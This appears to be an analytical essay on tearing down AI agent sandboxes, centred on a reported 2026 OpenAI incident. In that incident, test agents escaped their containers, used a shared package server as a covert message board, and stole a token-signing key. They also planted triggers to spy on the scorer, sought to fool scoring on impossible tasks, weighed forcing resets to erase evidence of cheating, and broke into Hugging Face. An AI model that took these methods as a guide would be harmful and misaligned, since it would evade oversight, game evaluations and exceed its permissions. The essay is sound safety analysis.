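*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how long restoring an earlier state takes for agents that repair code by trying several paths and backing out of the bad ones. Restoring by copying the files back and repeating the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds each time. Copying accounted for only 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes for 45%, and repeating the actions for 51%.

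Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine with E2B's software took 425 milliseconds. DeltaBox restores a checkpoint in 1.86 milliseconds by saving only what has changed since the last one and keeping a frozen copy of the process ready in memory. A typical step changed only about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the file system.

These agents go back to earlier states so often that saving and restoring took up 39–51% of their time on the older systems. An ordinary agent that loses its machine once would face the 14-second delay only once, which is a minor problem. However, repeating the actions takes longer when there are more of them, and an action that changed something outside the machine may not be safe to repeat.

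Agents also stop to wait for people or other agents. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 35,037 production sessions with coding agents. The sessions often paused for an approval, a result from another agent, or the next instruction. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, and some lasted overnight. The platform kept the sandbox throughout, because the session could not continue correctly without the state in it.

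The paper concludes that production agents are "often waiting, not finished". This complicates a rule that destroys the machine at task end, because the harness has to tell waiting from finishing. Treating every idle period as the end would destroy work in progress, while never doing so would leave abandoned machines running. The paper proposes that the harness mark a session as waiting and, where possible, record what should wake it or by when.

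For now, platforms rely largely on timers. AWS's microVMs can run for at most eight hours, whatever the agent is doing. Sreenivasa (2026) surveyed nine platforms in *Held While Waiting* and found that Amazon's AgentCore and Microsoft's hosted agents both default to a 15-minute idle timeout.

Mackey guesses that 99% of sandboxed agent runs need less than 15 minutes, and complains that providers design their limits around such runs. The median AOS-Bench trial took 40 minutes, a tenth of the trials took more than two and a half hours, and the longest took 21,623 seconds, which is so close to six hours that the benchmark probably cut it off. These trials show that agents already work for a large part of an eight-hour limit, although a benchmark built around whole workloads isn't a sample of ordinary use.

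Idle timers may cause more trouble than the ceiling. Most pauses in the production sessions would fit within 15 minutes, but an overnight wait for approval would not, and the agent would lose whatever it had not saved elsewhere.

### Losing what the agent learned

An agent that has worked on a project for a week may have learned which test always fails and which command actually builds the software. On a fresh machine without notes, it has to relearn both. Unlike the loss of working state, this happens even when every task finishes normally.

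Mackey's example is Phoenix.new, a Fly.io service whose agent stays on the same machine as the application it wrote. When users run into errors, the agent sees them in the logs and starts investigating. The example is attractive, but Mackey doesn't measure how much this improves the software.

A test of what agents lose when their environments are discarded should separate learning from saved set-up time. AOS-Bench has two modes that could be compared. Individual execution gives each task its own container, while stream execution uses one container for a whole series of tasks. Stream execution goes through the 200 seconds of set-up only once, which, as *AOS-Bench* acknowledges, favours it in comparisons of throughput. An agent in a lasting container can therefore seem to have learned something when it has only avoided repeated set-up. A cleaner test would restore the same snapshot before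 every task in both groups and vary only whether the agent receives notes from earlier tasks.

Much of what an agent learns about a project would probably fit into a few pages of text. The harness can save that text and add it to the context in the next session, so the agent doesn't need to keep a 100 GB disk to remember a build command. The plan files that Mackey dislikes are a crude version of this. Anthropic reports that a growing share of its agents' context persists across sessions, although persistent memory has its own security problems.

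If an agent gets a build to work by changing a setting and never records the change, it survives on a lasting disk but not in the notes. A developer in a hurry may just be glad that the build still works. A server administrator would call this configuration drift, because unrecorded changes make the machine harder to audit.

### Paying for machines that wait

Keeping a machine between uses avoids the cost of starting a new one, but the machine costs money while it sits idle. Whether keeping it is cheaper depends on how long it would wait for its next use.

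Sreenivasa ran customer-service agents on AgentCore and found that they spent nearly all their time waiting for the model. (Sreenivasa works for AWS but did the study independently.) The median wait was 2.7 seconds per reply, after which the agent computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. If w is the wait and c the computing time, a platform that gives every session its own environment holds

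(w + c) / c

environments for each processor core actually in use. With a wait of 2,740 milliseconds and 4.5 milliseconds of computing, that comes to about 610. With the highest estimate of computing time it is still about 70.

Processor time costs little while an environment waits. AgentCore doesn't charge for it during the wait, and Sreenivasa puts the cost of compute at a few per cent of the cost of the model's tokens. A customer is more likely to reach the limit on active sessions, which is 5,000 per account, or 2,500 in most regions, because idle sessions count towards it.

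When nobody is coming back to an environment, destroying it promptly is cheaper than keeping it. The conversations lasted 33 seconds on average. AgentCore holds the environment for those 33 seconds if the client closes the session when the conversation ends, but for 933 seconds, or 28 times as long, if the client leaves it to the 15-minute timer.

Sharing environments would save even more. In Sreenivasa's simulation, putting 64 conversations into each environment reduced the number needed from 1,008 to 17 and delayed 99% of replies by at most 40 milliseconds. But sharing removes the isolation between sessions. Sreenivasa leaves open how sessions could share idle time without the risk of losing that isolation.

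Huang, Ma and colleagues found that compute made up as much as 42% of the total cost of running an agent, far above Sreenivasa's few per cent. The difference probably comes from the agents. The costly ones in the TrEnv-X study drive web browsers, use more than a gigabyte of memory and run for minutes at a time, and the cost calculation covers the whole period. The calculation also uses the price of a cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Sreenivasa's agents answered short retail enquiries with the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5.

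Vendors of durable machines cut the cost of idle time by putting the machines to sleep. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems with the Aries Experimentation Framework*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the processors in agents' sandboxes were idle more than 80% of the time. Using recorded tool calls and AWS's prices, they calculated the cost of shutting the sandbox down after each call and restoring it from a snapshot for the next one. The cost of running the sandbox fell by 65%, but saving and restoring the snapshots brought the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving the machine on.

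If leaving the machine on costs 1, using snapshots costs 4.9 in total, of which 0.35 is for running the sandbox and 4.55 is for the snapshots. The snapshots save only 0.65 in running costs. To break even, they would have to cost about a seventh as much, or the idle gaps would have to be about seven times longer.

The calculation covers sandboxes that stop and resume many times within one task and need their state restored each time. It doesn't apply to teardown at task end, because a machine that the operator destroys after its task needs no such snapshot. The result is instead a reason not to suspend long-lived machines too readily. Suspending them is probably worthwhile during the pauses of several minutes that coding agents take in production, which are much more than seven times as long as a typical wait for the model. Even then, suspension doesn't free every resource, because AWS counts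 suspended microVMs against the customer's memory quota.

Wu and colleagues' system, Tide, saves memory without stopping the machine. It keeps the harness and each substantial tool call in separate regions of memory. During a long wait for the model, Tide moves the harness's region to disk, and when a tool exits, Tide discards that tool's region. In replays of six tasks on each of three coding agents, total memory use over time fell by 34–45%, and the harness took 1.1–5.1% longer. Wu and colleagues used only one recorded run per task and agent, so the exact percentages may not hold up. Tide applies teardown to a single tool call. The harness detects when the tool has finished, so the host can free the tool's memory without inferring which memory is no longer needed.

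### Keeping the state and discarding the machine

The best reply to Mackey is that an operator can destroy the machine and keep the state. Context's *Durable agents on ephemeral compute* (2026) describes a system built this way. Context is also a vendor. It destroys each sandbox when the session ends and keeps three kinds of state elsewhere:

- a workflow engine records each step of the agent's plan and whether it is complete
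- an append-only log records the model's output and the agent's working memory as they are produced
- a file store, which Context calls the Drive, holds finished work

If a sandbox fails mid-job, the workflow engine resends the unfinished steps, the log restores the session, and a new sandbox takes over. The new sandbox starts in under 10 seconds if there is spare capacity, or in 60 to 90 seconds if the platform has to add a server. Context gives an illustrative example of a three-hour build that finishes on its third sandbox while the user notices only a short reconnection, but reports no failure rates.

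This separation prevents most loss of working state. It doesn't save what existed only inside the sandbox, such as a running test server or unpublished files on the scratch disk. The agent has to recreate these from the record, which is closer to the 14-second restore that Dong and colleagues measured than to the 2-millisecond one. Repeating steps can also repeat their effects, such as sending an email twice. Context relies on the workflow engine's history to prevent this, but a crash after the email goes out and before the engine records it could still result in a duplicate.

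Separation can also prevent the loss of learning if the agent writes useful notes and the harness supplies them in the next task. It doesn't avoid rebuilding, since a new machine still needs its packages; that requires clean snapshots like those Readie uses. Separation also lets the operator delete the machine during an overnight wait and pay nothing for it until morning, with one restart needed to resume.

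An operator who combines clean snapshots with separate state can therefore avoid most of the four drawbacks. However, somebody has to build and run the log, the workflow engine and the file store, which is the kind of workaround Mackey objects to. The extra work is probably modest for a large platform, but a persistent machine is much easier for one developer with one project.

Fly.io's design narrows the disagreement because its durable environments also use replaceable machines and can be reset. According to *The Design & Implementation of Sprites*, a Sprite's data live in remote object storage and nothing depends on the local disk, so the machine can be replaced without losing the data. Mackey also recommends checkpoints in case an agent breaks something. Restoring one takes about a second and discards everything that has happened since the checkpoint.

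The two designs still differ in what they keep by default. A Sprite keeps its entire disk, including things nobody meant to keep. Simon Willison notes that Claude Code comes installed on a Sprite and signs the user in to an existing Anthropic account on first use, and that login presumably persists too. Context's system keeps only the recorded events and published files.

Separation helps least with work that has no end. Mackey had Claude write a program to manage the family's devices, and has run it for a month on the Sprite where Claude built it, with no plans to stop. Mackey expects a lot of software to be built and run this way, though most of the Fly.io team apparently don't. Such a program never finishes its task, so the operator has no end point at which to destroy the machine. Teardown by default can still allow it as an approved exception, with a named person responsible for it.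 That is manageable for one household program, but a company with thousands of them would have to review thousands of exceptions.

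## The case that persistence lies outside the environment

An agent that can write to any system outside its environment can leave something there that outlasts the environment. People who stress this conclude that teardown deletes the least important part of an agent's work. The agent that wrote the weekly sales report left behind a storage bucket, a file and an email just by doing its job, and an agent with a reason to leave things behind could leave far more.

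What an agent leaves outside the environment matters only if it has some effect later. Another agent may read it, an account or key may still work, or a program may keep running on somebody else's machine. These correspond to the state, access and running code in the definition of persistence. A session log also outlives the machine, but it has no such effect if no agent can read it.

The most detailed evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. During tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Where the agents kept their notes matters more to the argument about teardown than the break-in itself.

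OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the independent account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which AI agents read for them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for events before and after those dates.

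### Separate containers, one package server

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. Many of these containers had no direct internet access, but the agents still needed to install software. OpenAI therefore ran an Artifactory package server inside its research network, which fetched packages from outside and kept copies. Many runs used the same server, and OpenAI had given their agents a shared credential for it. An agent in one container could read whatever an agent in another container wrote there.

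The earliest file that OpenAI has found from an agent on this server dates from 20 April. On 8 May an agent left another by accident while trying to reach documents that it needed for its task but that its container could not fetch. Four days later an agent missing a protein database file deliberately left a request: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its reasoning text, the agent rated the chance of an answer as low. On 13 May other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the server gradually became a message board. Up to this point the agents had not needed to break into the server, because the shared credential let them write to it.

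When OpenAI reviewed the model's training, it found that most such notes and files began as external memory that an agent saved in some outside system. Other agents then found them, inferred that they were not alone, and started using the same system to collaborate. A rule against agents contacting each other would not have covered the first step, because the agent was only saving something for itself.

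The server already held notes when agents obtained administrator access on 26 June and created two administrator accounts. Three days later they were running their own commands on the server through plug-ins they had installed. State, access and running code were now all outside any agent's container, so destroying every container at OpenAI would have removed none of them.

### A rebuild that cleared the notes

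The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not yet know that the board existed or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May.

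OpenAI had in effect turned the shared server into one of Fowler's phoenix servers. The rebuild removed notes the responders did not know about, and presumably the agents' accounts and plug-ins too.

Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first message on a new board to the afternoon of 8 July, less than three days after the rebuild. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had started two boards that day. The agent that started the larger one did not know about the other, which was already in use. Since the old notes were gone, the agents had to rediscover that the server could carry messages, and they did so at least twice within hours.

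One likely reason is the model's training. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persevere with difficult tasks and to collaborate. Part of that training happened while the first message board existed. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one training run. It believes that training reinforced this behaviour and probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of using the package server as a message board later.

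If so, the model's weights also carried something out of the disposable containers. Training is meant to do this. The developer scores each attempt and adjusts the model, so the model keeps what it learned in a container after the container is gone. Teardown can't prevent that without defeating the purpose of training. However, the evidence doesn't show whether the behavior was a habit learned in training or a fresh discovery. The founder of the larger board had noticed that many other agents were using the server, and then worked out in its reasoning text that directory names could carry messages. A capable model might have managed this without having seen a message board.

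### 70,000 messages

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the larger board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents needed no more access to post than to install a package.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program using one specified flaw. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and much of what they shared was research into how it worked. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scoring program.

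The board let one agent build on another's work. About ten hours after the board was founded, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted a compressed file of its findings. After reading it, the new agent concluded in its reasoning text that it did not need to inspect a piece of source code again. It later organised projects involving hundreds of agents. Although it had its own container, it had effectively started with the results of ten hours of another agent's work.

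But the two agents were running at the same time, and so were most of the others. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for several days. Much of the traffic on the board therefore passed between live agents, which a rule about what happens at the end of a task does not address. That traffic was possible because the environments were not isolated from one another while they existed. The evidence about persistence in the strict sense is much narrower than the 70,000 messages. It consists mostly of what happened when an agent stopped, when a container reset, and when new agents arrived after the attack.

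### Reports from agents that had stopped

An ExploitGym agent stops once it submits its answer, and scoring happens afterwards, so no agent could watch it. One agent suggested that an agent could leave a small program in its container before submitting. The program would detect when the scorer read the answer file, then post what it had recorded on the board.

Wijk and colleagues traced how the idea developed and counted 351 messages connected with triggers. Several early triggers went off by mistake when the agents that set them touched the file themselves. On 9 July a few worked, but they showed only that some process had read the file. On 11 July one agent, with considerable technical help from others, left a trigger that reported the first part of the exact command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to aim their own triggers better.

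The agents that set the triggers could not benefit from the results and risked spoiling their own scores. A finished run gave the rest of the group information that no live agent could have obtained.

However, a trigger could fire only because the container kept running after the agent stopped, at least until the scorer had finished. The operator can't safely delete the machine until the scorer has examined the agent's work. A harness that killed all of the agent's leftover processes before scoring, or cut off the container's network access, would have stopped the triggers from reporting. The finding is therefore a reason for stricter teardown. It supports the opposing position only in that a report, once posted, stayed on the board.

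### Resets that erased memory but not messages

An agent's container occasionally reset, and the agents tried hard to find out why. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had posted since then remained on the server.

Some agents considered deliberately causing a reset to remove evidence of cheating from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any of them had succeeded by 13 July, but resets that the agents did not cause still erased parts of transcripts. When the researchers tried to trace 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, they found that a reset had erased one agent's record of writing two of them. That agent later came across some of its own messages and wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The researchers estimated that resets removed the record of 3–4% of what agents did after finding the board.

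The agents also adapted to the resets. Some apparently began saving copies of their notes on the board so they would survive. One built a program that posted a regular signal from its container, so the others would know when the reset had happened by when the signals stopped.

This result is awkward for teardown by default, because an agent that expects to lose its disk has a reason to store things elsewhere, just as Mackey's developers set up outside storage for agents whose sandboxes won't last. If the operator provides no approved place for notes, deleting the machine may lead the agent to use an unapproved one. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few agents that already had access to a message board. Still, it gives operators a practical reason to offer a declared channel for notes as well as finished work.

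### A key left for whoever came next

The clearest case of persistence came on 19 July. Six days earlier, agents had stolen the key that the package server used to sign its access tokens. A token signed with that key could give its holder administrator rights.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test run, using a different unreleased model, searched parts of the server that anyone on the network could read. They found key material that the earlier agents had left there, the means to decrypt it, and code for making tokens. They made a new administrator token, and the server accepted it. Later in the same run, they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

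These agents had no shared memory with the earlier ones. They ran on a different model, in different containers, after most of the agents in the original attack had stopped. The files on the server were enough to give them the access the earlier agents had gained. OpenAI points out that they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because they could produce new credentials at any time. A clean-up that looked only for suspicious processes would have found nothing. Revoking individual tokens would not have been enough either, since anyone with the key could make more, so OpenAI would have had to replace the key.

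Wijk and colleagues noticed a milder example, in which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July after one had accidentally impersonated another. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice. The researchers did not follow this further because it fell outside the dates they were studying, but it suggests that working methods can survive on a shared server as easily as files.

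### What responders had to remove

The clean-up gives a rough measure of how much the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders at OpenAI

- terminated six pods, which are groups of containers on a cluster, that the agents had created
- disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages
- removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created

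They also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised. Then they began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its management system, a database and the storage behind them.

These numbers are only a rough guide, since a repository could hold one message or thousands and an administrator account might never have been used. The list omits the signing key, which mattered more than the 22 accounts because it could have been used to create any number of new ones. It also includes only what responders found. Still, deleting the agents' own containers would not have removed any of the listed items.

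The table lists the main things that agents left behind during the whole incident and shows whether deleting the responsible agent's container would have removed them.

| What the agents left | Where it was | Removed with the container? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, shared files and stolen credentials | Package server | No |
| Administrator accounts | Package server | No |
| Access tokens valid for one year | Issued by the package server | Only the copy in the container |
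| Plug-ins that ran commands | Package server | No |
| A substitute for a trusted container image | Package server | No |
| A script that waited for instructions | Hugging Face's production systems | No |
| Files and credentials in transit | An account on an outside storage service | No |
| Triggers that reported on the scorer | The agent's own container | Yes |

The agents obtained access tokens on 9 July that were valid for a year, far longer than the single run each container served. OpenAI reports that later attempts to turn the tokens into administrator access failed. Even if OpenAI had deleted the containers that same day, any copy of a token on the message board could still have worked the following summer.

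Agents replaced the server's stored copy of a trusted image with their own version, which could have undermined teardown. If OpenAI's test system had then created a new container from that image, the container would have run the agents' code from the start. The exposure formula assumes clean restarts, but this restart would have spread the compromise. OpenAI found no evidence that it happened.

OpenAI could not control what agents left on other companies' systems. Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also installed a script there that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results. OpenAI could stop the agents that were sending the commands, but it could not delete a program on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access on 13 July.

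### When the containers were destroyed

Neither account establishes how soon OpenAI destroyed a container after its run. OpenAI describes the containers as isolated and "per-run", so each run had its own, but gives no time or rule for deletion. The triggers show that at least some containers still existed when scoring began.

Of the 100 messages that Wijk and colleagues tried to trace, three appeared after the transcript of the agent that probably wrote them had ended. The gaps were about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours. A background program had posted the last of the three, so the container must still have been running. The researchers think the agent was probably running too and that the end of its transcript is missing, but they accept that the container may have kept running after the agent stopped.

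The incident therefore provides no comparison between prompt and late teardown. The timing would have made no difference for most of the items in the table, because they were outside the container from the moment the agent posted or created them. Prompt deletion would mainly have affected the triggers and the background programs.

The events of 12 July help to test the claim that teardown removes the least important part. At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. All eleven agents that their analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply, even though the messages, files and stolen credentials were still there.

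Ending the runs seems to have stopped most of the activity for a time, which is important for an operator. It was probably not the only cause, because the attack had also failed to find anything useful about the scorer. Still, tens of thousands of messages did little without agents to act on them. Ending the runs did not prevent other agents from picking up the material a week later.

### The reply that the server was an undeclared channel

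Defenders of teardown by default can answer that their rule requires deleting containers and also forbids anything from surviving except through a declared channel. OpenAI had not approved the package server as a place for agents to leave notes for each other, and it describes the agents as collaborating through "unapproved channels". On this reading, the incident shows that the agents broke the rule, not that the rule is wrong.

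This is largely right. Neither account mentions OpenAI having such a rule. It used disposable containers, but agents could also write to a shared server, with no policy on what they could leave there. If the May agents had only been able to read packages, they could not have used the shared credential to write their notes. The incident is a poor test of teardown by default because OpenAI was doing only the easier part, which is disposing of containers.

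A rule that nothing leaves a container except through a declared channel might also have led to an earlier response. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to a test in which agents were using the package server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They had to judge how serious the behaviour was, and they judged it wrongly. Under the rule, a single note on the server would have been a violation, regardless of its content or the agent's aim. That would have given them a reason to intervene eight days before the server's collapse led to a security incident.

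But anyone who gives this reply also accepts much of the opposing case. If safety depends on controlling the channels, then deleting the machine is the easy part, and the operator also needs a complete list of the places where an agent can leave something. OpenAI knew that its agents could reach the package server, which it had set up to keep them off the public internet, but it did not recognise that the server could store messages. After the rebuild, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential and restricted the requests that agents could make, yet the agents had a new board within days. One of the boards worked because the server kept the names of pages that agents had asked for. An operator who listed only the places where agents had permission to upload files would have missed it.

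More capable agents will presumably find more of these places. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI has since narrowed its agents' network access and moved risky work into microVMs, but it also relies on closer monitoring and changes to training. If a list of channels can never be complete, a rule that depends on such a list will sometimes fail unnoticed. The rule is still worth having because it defines what counts as a failure once someone does notice.

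We shouldn't expect ordinary agents to behave like this, because these had very large budgets, impossible tasks and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The incident shows little about routine leftovers such as the forgotten storage bucket, except how useful they can be to an agent that finds them.

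Wider use of teardown could have prevented some of the damage. OpenAI rebuilt the package server once, because it had to, and lost nothing that its agents were supposed to keep there. If it had then rebuilt the server from a clean image every night, the key material that agents left on 13 July would probably not have been there on 19 July. But the agents could have started again each day, and the model would still have had whatever it learned in training. OpenAI also could not have rebuilt Hugging Face's machines or the outside storage service, because it didn't own them.

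## Whether teardown settles what counts as unsupervised persistence

A company that wants to control what its agents leave behind can write the rule in two ways. It can forbid an outcome:

> An agent must not persist unsupervised beyond its task.

Or it can give the operator a duty:

> When a task ends, the operator must destroy everything in the execution environment, except what a responsible person has declared and approved.

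To enforce a ban on unsupervised persistence, someone has to establish what an agent left behind, whether it amounts to persistence, and whether anyone was supervising it. Under a rule that environments are torn down by default, an auditor checks whether the environment still exists and compares anything left of it with a list of approvals.

Under teardown by default, if a process is still running in the container an hour after the task, the operator has broken the teardown rule, whatever the agent's motive. The rule applies equally to a scratch file that nobody remembers and one that the agent hid.

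However, an operator can't follow the teardown rule without deciding when a task ends, where the environment ends and what an approval covers, because someone has to specify which machines the software deletes and when. The ban depends on similar decisions, but a company can adopt a ban without noticing that it hasn't made them.

### Three definitions the operator has to supply

The end of a task is easy to confuse with the end of a program. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes agents that run as ordinary operating-system processes. When an agent exits, its memory disappears but its files remain. An agent running out of context can replace itself with a fresh instance of the same program, which has the same instructions but an empty memory. It can also start child agents, each with its own assignment, and leave them working in the background.

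If the task ended whenever a process exited, an agent that exited a process to refresh its memory would lose its machine halfway through the job. Waiting for every process to exit would let a child agent keep the machine alive indefinitely. The operator should therefore tie the end of the task to the assignment. Under a workable definition, the task ends when the harness returns a result, a person cancels the job, or a deadline passes, whichever comes first. The agent must not be able to move the deadline. Waiting for a person's approval doesn't end the task, but the deadline still applies.

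Teardown is harder to judge when storage sits at the edge of the environment, as Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* illustrates. Deleting a sandbox destroys a disk that the operator defined as part of it, but only detaches a disk that the operator created separately. The next sandbox that attaches the separate disk has access to the old files. The delete command is the same in both cases, so a log entry of the deletion doesn't establish that the files are gone. Google also describes a shared workspace in which several agents use one disk, so one agent finishing its task is no reason to delete it.

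Some state is never stored on the machine. TanStack's developer guide *Build a Sandbox Adapter* explains that a sandboxed run has two parts that persist separately: the conversation and the sandbox side, which includes the record of which sandbox to resume and the log of the run. A developer can keep both, either or neither.

For the teardown rule, the environment should include the machine, its memory, every disk the operator created for the task, and every copy of these that the operator or its cloud provider makes. If copies were left out, a provider could follow the rule by deleting the machine and still keep a perfect replica. The definition doesn't cover the conversation or the session log, so the operator needs a separate rule for how long to keep them and who may load them into a later task.

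An approval to keep files should also specify whether it covers data or something that will run. Suppose a developer approves keeping a project folder, expecting source code. The folder may also contain a git hook, a script that version-control software runs automatically when the developer saves a change. The developer would then have unknowingly approved code that will later run on their own computer.

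### Six cases

The table uses the definitions above to apply both rules to six things that might remain after a task. Persistence counts as supervised if someone responsible has approved it or is watching it.

| What remains | Under the ban | Under the teardown rule |
|---|---|---|
| A background process in the container | Probably a violation, unless someone is watching it | Violation |
| A snapshot that the platform keeps | Unclear | Violation unless declared and approved |
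| A warm container, reused for another task | Unclear | Violation if it has already run a task |
| A deliverable that is itself a running service | Allowed while someone supervises it | Allowed if declared and approved |
| A note on a shared server | Violation if nobody approved it | Not covered |
| A scheduled job in the user's cloud account | Violation unless the user wanted it | Not covered |

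A background process that is still running after the task ends seems to fall under the ban on unsupervised persistence. But the company may have an automatic monitor that lists every process on its machines, and someone would have to decide whether a list nobody reads counts as supervision. Under the teardown rule, the process shouldn't be running in either case, because its container should no longer exist.

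A stored snapshot does nothing until someone restores it, so it is hard to say that an agent is persisting. The agent may not know the snapshot exists, since the platform made it. Snapshots also vary in what they contain. TanStack's *Portable Sandbox Snapshots* describes one that saves finished files and puts them into a new sandbox for a later run. Blaxel's *Persistent agent sandbox*, a vendor's product page, advertises keeping files, memory and running processes between runs, while charges for active computing stop. A process saved this way isn't running when an auditor looks, but it continues from where it stopped when the sandbox resumes.

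The teardown rule handles both kinds the same way if copies count as part of the environment. A snapshot the operator made of a clean machine before any task is a template and needs no exception. Copies are easy to forget. Google's worked example of saving one sandbox's disk and restoring it into another ends with six delete commands, covering two sandboxes, two disk claims, the snapshot, and the settings for making snapshots. An operator who ran only the first two would delete both sandboxes but leave all the data in place.

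A "warm" container can be one that is waiting for its first task or one that is being reused. Google's warm pools are the first kind. They hold standby containers with empty disks, five in its example, so that a new session starts in under a second. These containers comply with the teardown rule because none has run a task. A container that has finished one task and receives another doesn't comply, however carefully the operator has cleaned it. Under the ban on unsupervised persistence, its compliance would depend on whether the cleaning missed anything, which nobody knows.

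This strict verdict rules out systems such as TrEnv-X, which cleans and reuses sandboxes. An operator could declare the reused parts, such as the network set-up, as an exception and explain why they carry nothing over. The verdict is still a sensible default, because standby containers provide much of the speed of reuse without the doubt about whether anything carries over.

If a manager asks an agent to build a booking website and put it online, the website has to keep running after the agent finishes. It is usually best to declare the website's code as the deliverable, start it on a separate machine that has an owner, and destroy the machine on which the agent built it, along with the agent's credentials, scratch files and half-finished experiments.

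A harder case is a service that itself contains an agent, such as one that answers customers' emails. The service satisfies the teardown rule once somebody approves it. If that person changes jobs and nobody reads the agent's replies, the approval still stands, so the service still counts as supervised under the definition above. Both rules would wrongly allow it to keep running, which is a reason to require that every approval name a current owner and an end date.

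The note on a shared server was the main form of persistence in the OpenAI incident. The teardown rule as written doesn't cover it, because once the agent posted it, the note was outside the environment. The ban does cover it, but a company that enforced the ban literally would also have to examine every comment an agent leaves in a shared document and decide which ones somebody had approved.

An agent might create a daily job because the user asked for a price check every morning. It might also create one to retry a failed upload, then finish the task another way and fail to delete the job. Teardown deletes neither job, because both run on the cloud company's machines, and the two can look identical in the cloud account. The ban on unsupervised persistence allows the first job and prohibits the second, which is surely right, but someone has to find each job and ask the user whether they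 wanted it.

The ban covers all six cases, but someone often has to investigate before deciding whether it was violated. Under the teardown rule, the operator can settle the first three cases from its own records and an approver decides the fourth, but the last two aren't covered. A clause against undeclared channels would make the note and the forgotten job violations too, but the operator would have to enforce it through network limits and credentials while the agent is working.

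A company therefore has reason to keep both rules. Under the teardown rule, anything undeclared that an auditor finds in an old environment is a breach, which is enough to identify one class of violations. But the rule doesn't define unsupervised persistence, and an agent that passes this test may still have left something elsewhere.

### The wording of proposals against replication

Several AI policy proposals restrict something close to persistence, usually a system's ability to copy itself. The best known comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and other countries. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, would rule out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The restriction covers making exact copies and creating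 new systems with similar or greater abilities.

Copying and persisting overlap only partly. An agent can persist without copying anything if nobody deletes its container, and an agent that starts a helper for ten minutes may have made a copy that doesn't persist. The IDAIS line is also about what a system is able to do, while teardown deals with what is left after it acts. A model that could copy itself could still do so after the operator deleted its container.

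A teardown clause would fill a gap in the IDAIS wording, which puts no time limit on an approval. Many agent products let an agent start sub-agents that run on the same model. On a broad reading of that wording, these are new systems of similar ability, so each would need a person's approval. With a teardown clause, the person could approve sub-agents for the length of the task, and any running in the environment would stop when the operator destroyed it. The clause might read: "Any copy made for a task must end with the task, unless a person approves its continuation." The clause would not stop a copy on somebody else's server.

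The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, alongside breaking into computer systems. The red line covers only unauthorized copies, so if an investigator finds a running copy of an agent, the operator can always claim that the original instruction implied permission. A teardown clause would make permission lapse at the end of the task, so a copy still running the next day would be unauthorized unless the operator could produce a record of permission.

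The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes designs that allow AI systems to "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown", or control weapons of mass destruction, and it makes no exception for approval. It also calls for an off-switch that works promptly. A teardown clause would mainly add regular testing of that switch. An operator who destroys every environment at the end of its task tests part of the off-switch many times a day, and will probably notice if that part stops working. Teardown doesn't test whether the whole agent stops, because a harness running elsewhere can start a new container and carry on.

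*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for preventing human extinction from AI, includes the safety condition that no AI should be capable of breaking out of its environment. Teardown can't replace this condition or make it easier to meet, since it relies on the environment's boundary and the operator can't delete what has escaped. Teardown would limit what an agent can build up while the boundary holds. An agent that works in one sealed environment for a year satisfies the condition, but may have accumulated a great deal of software and knowledge that nobody has looked at.

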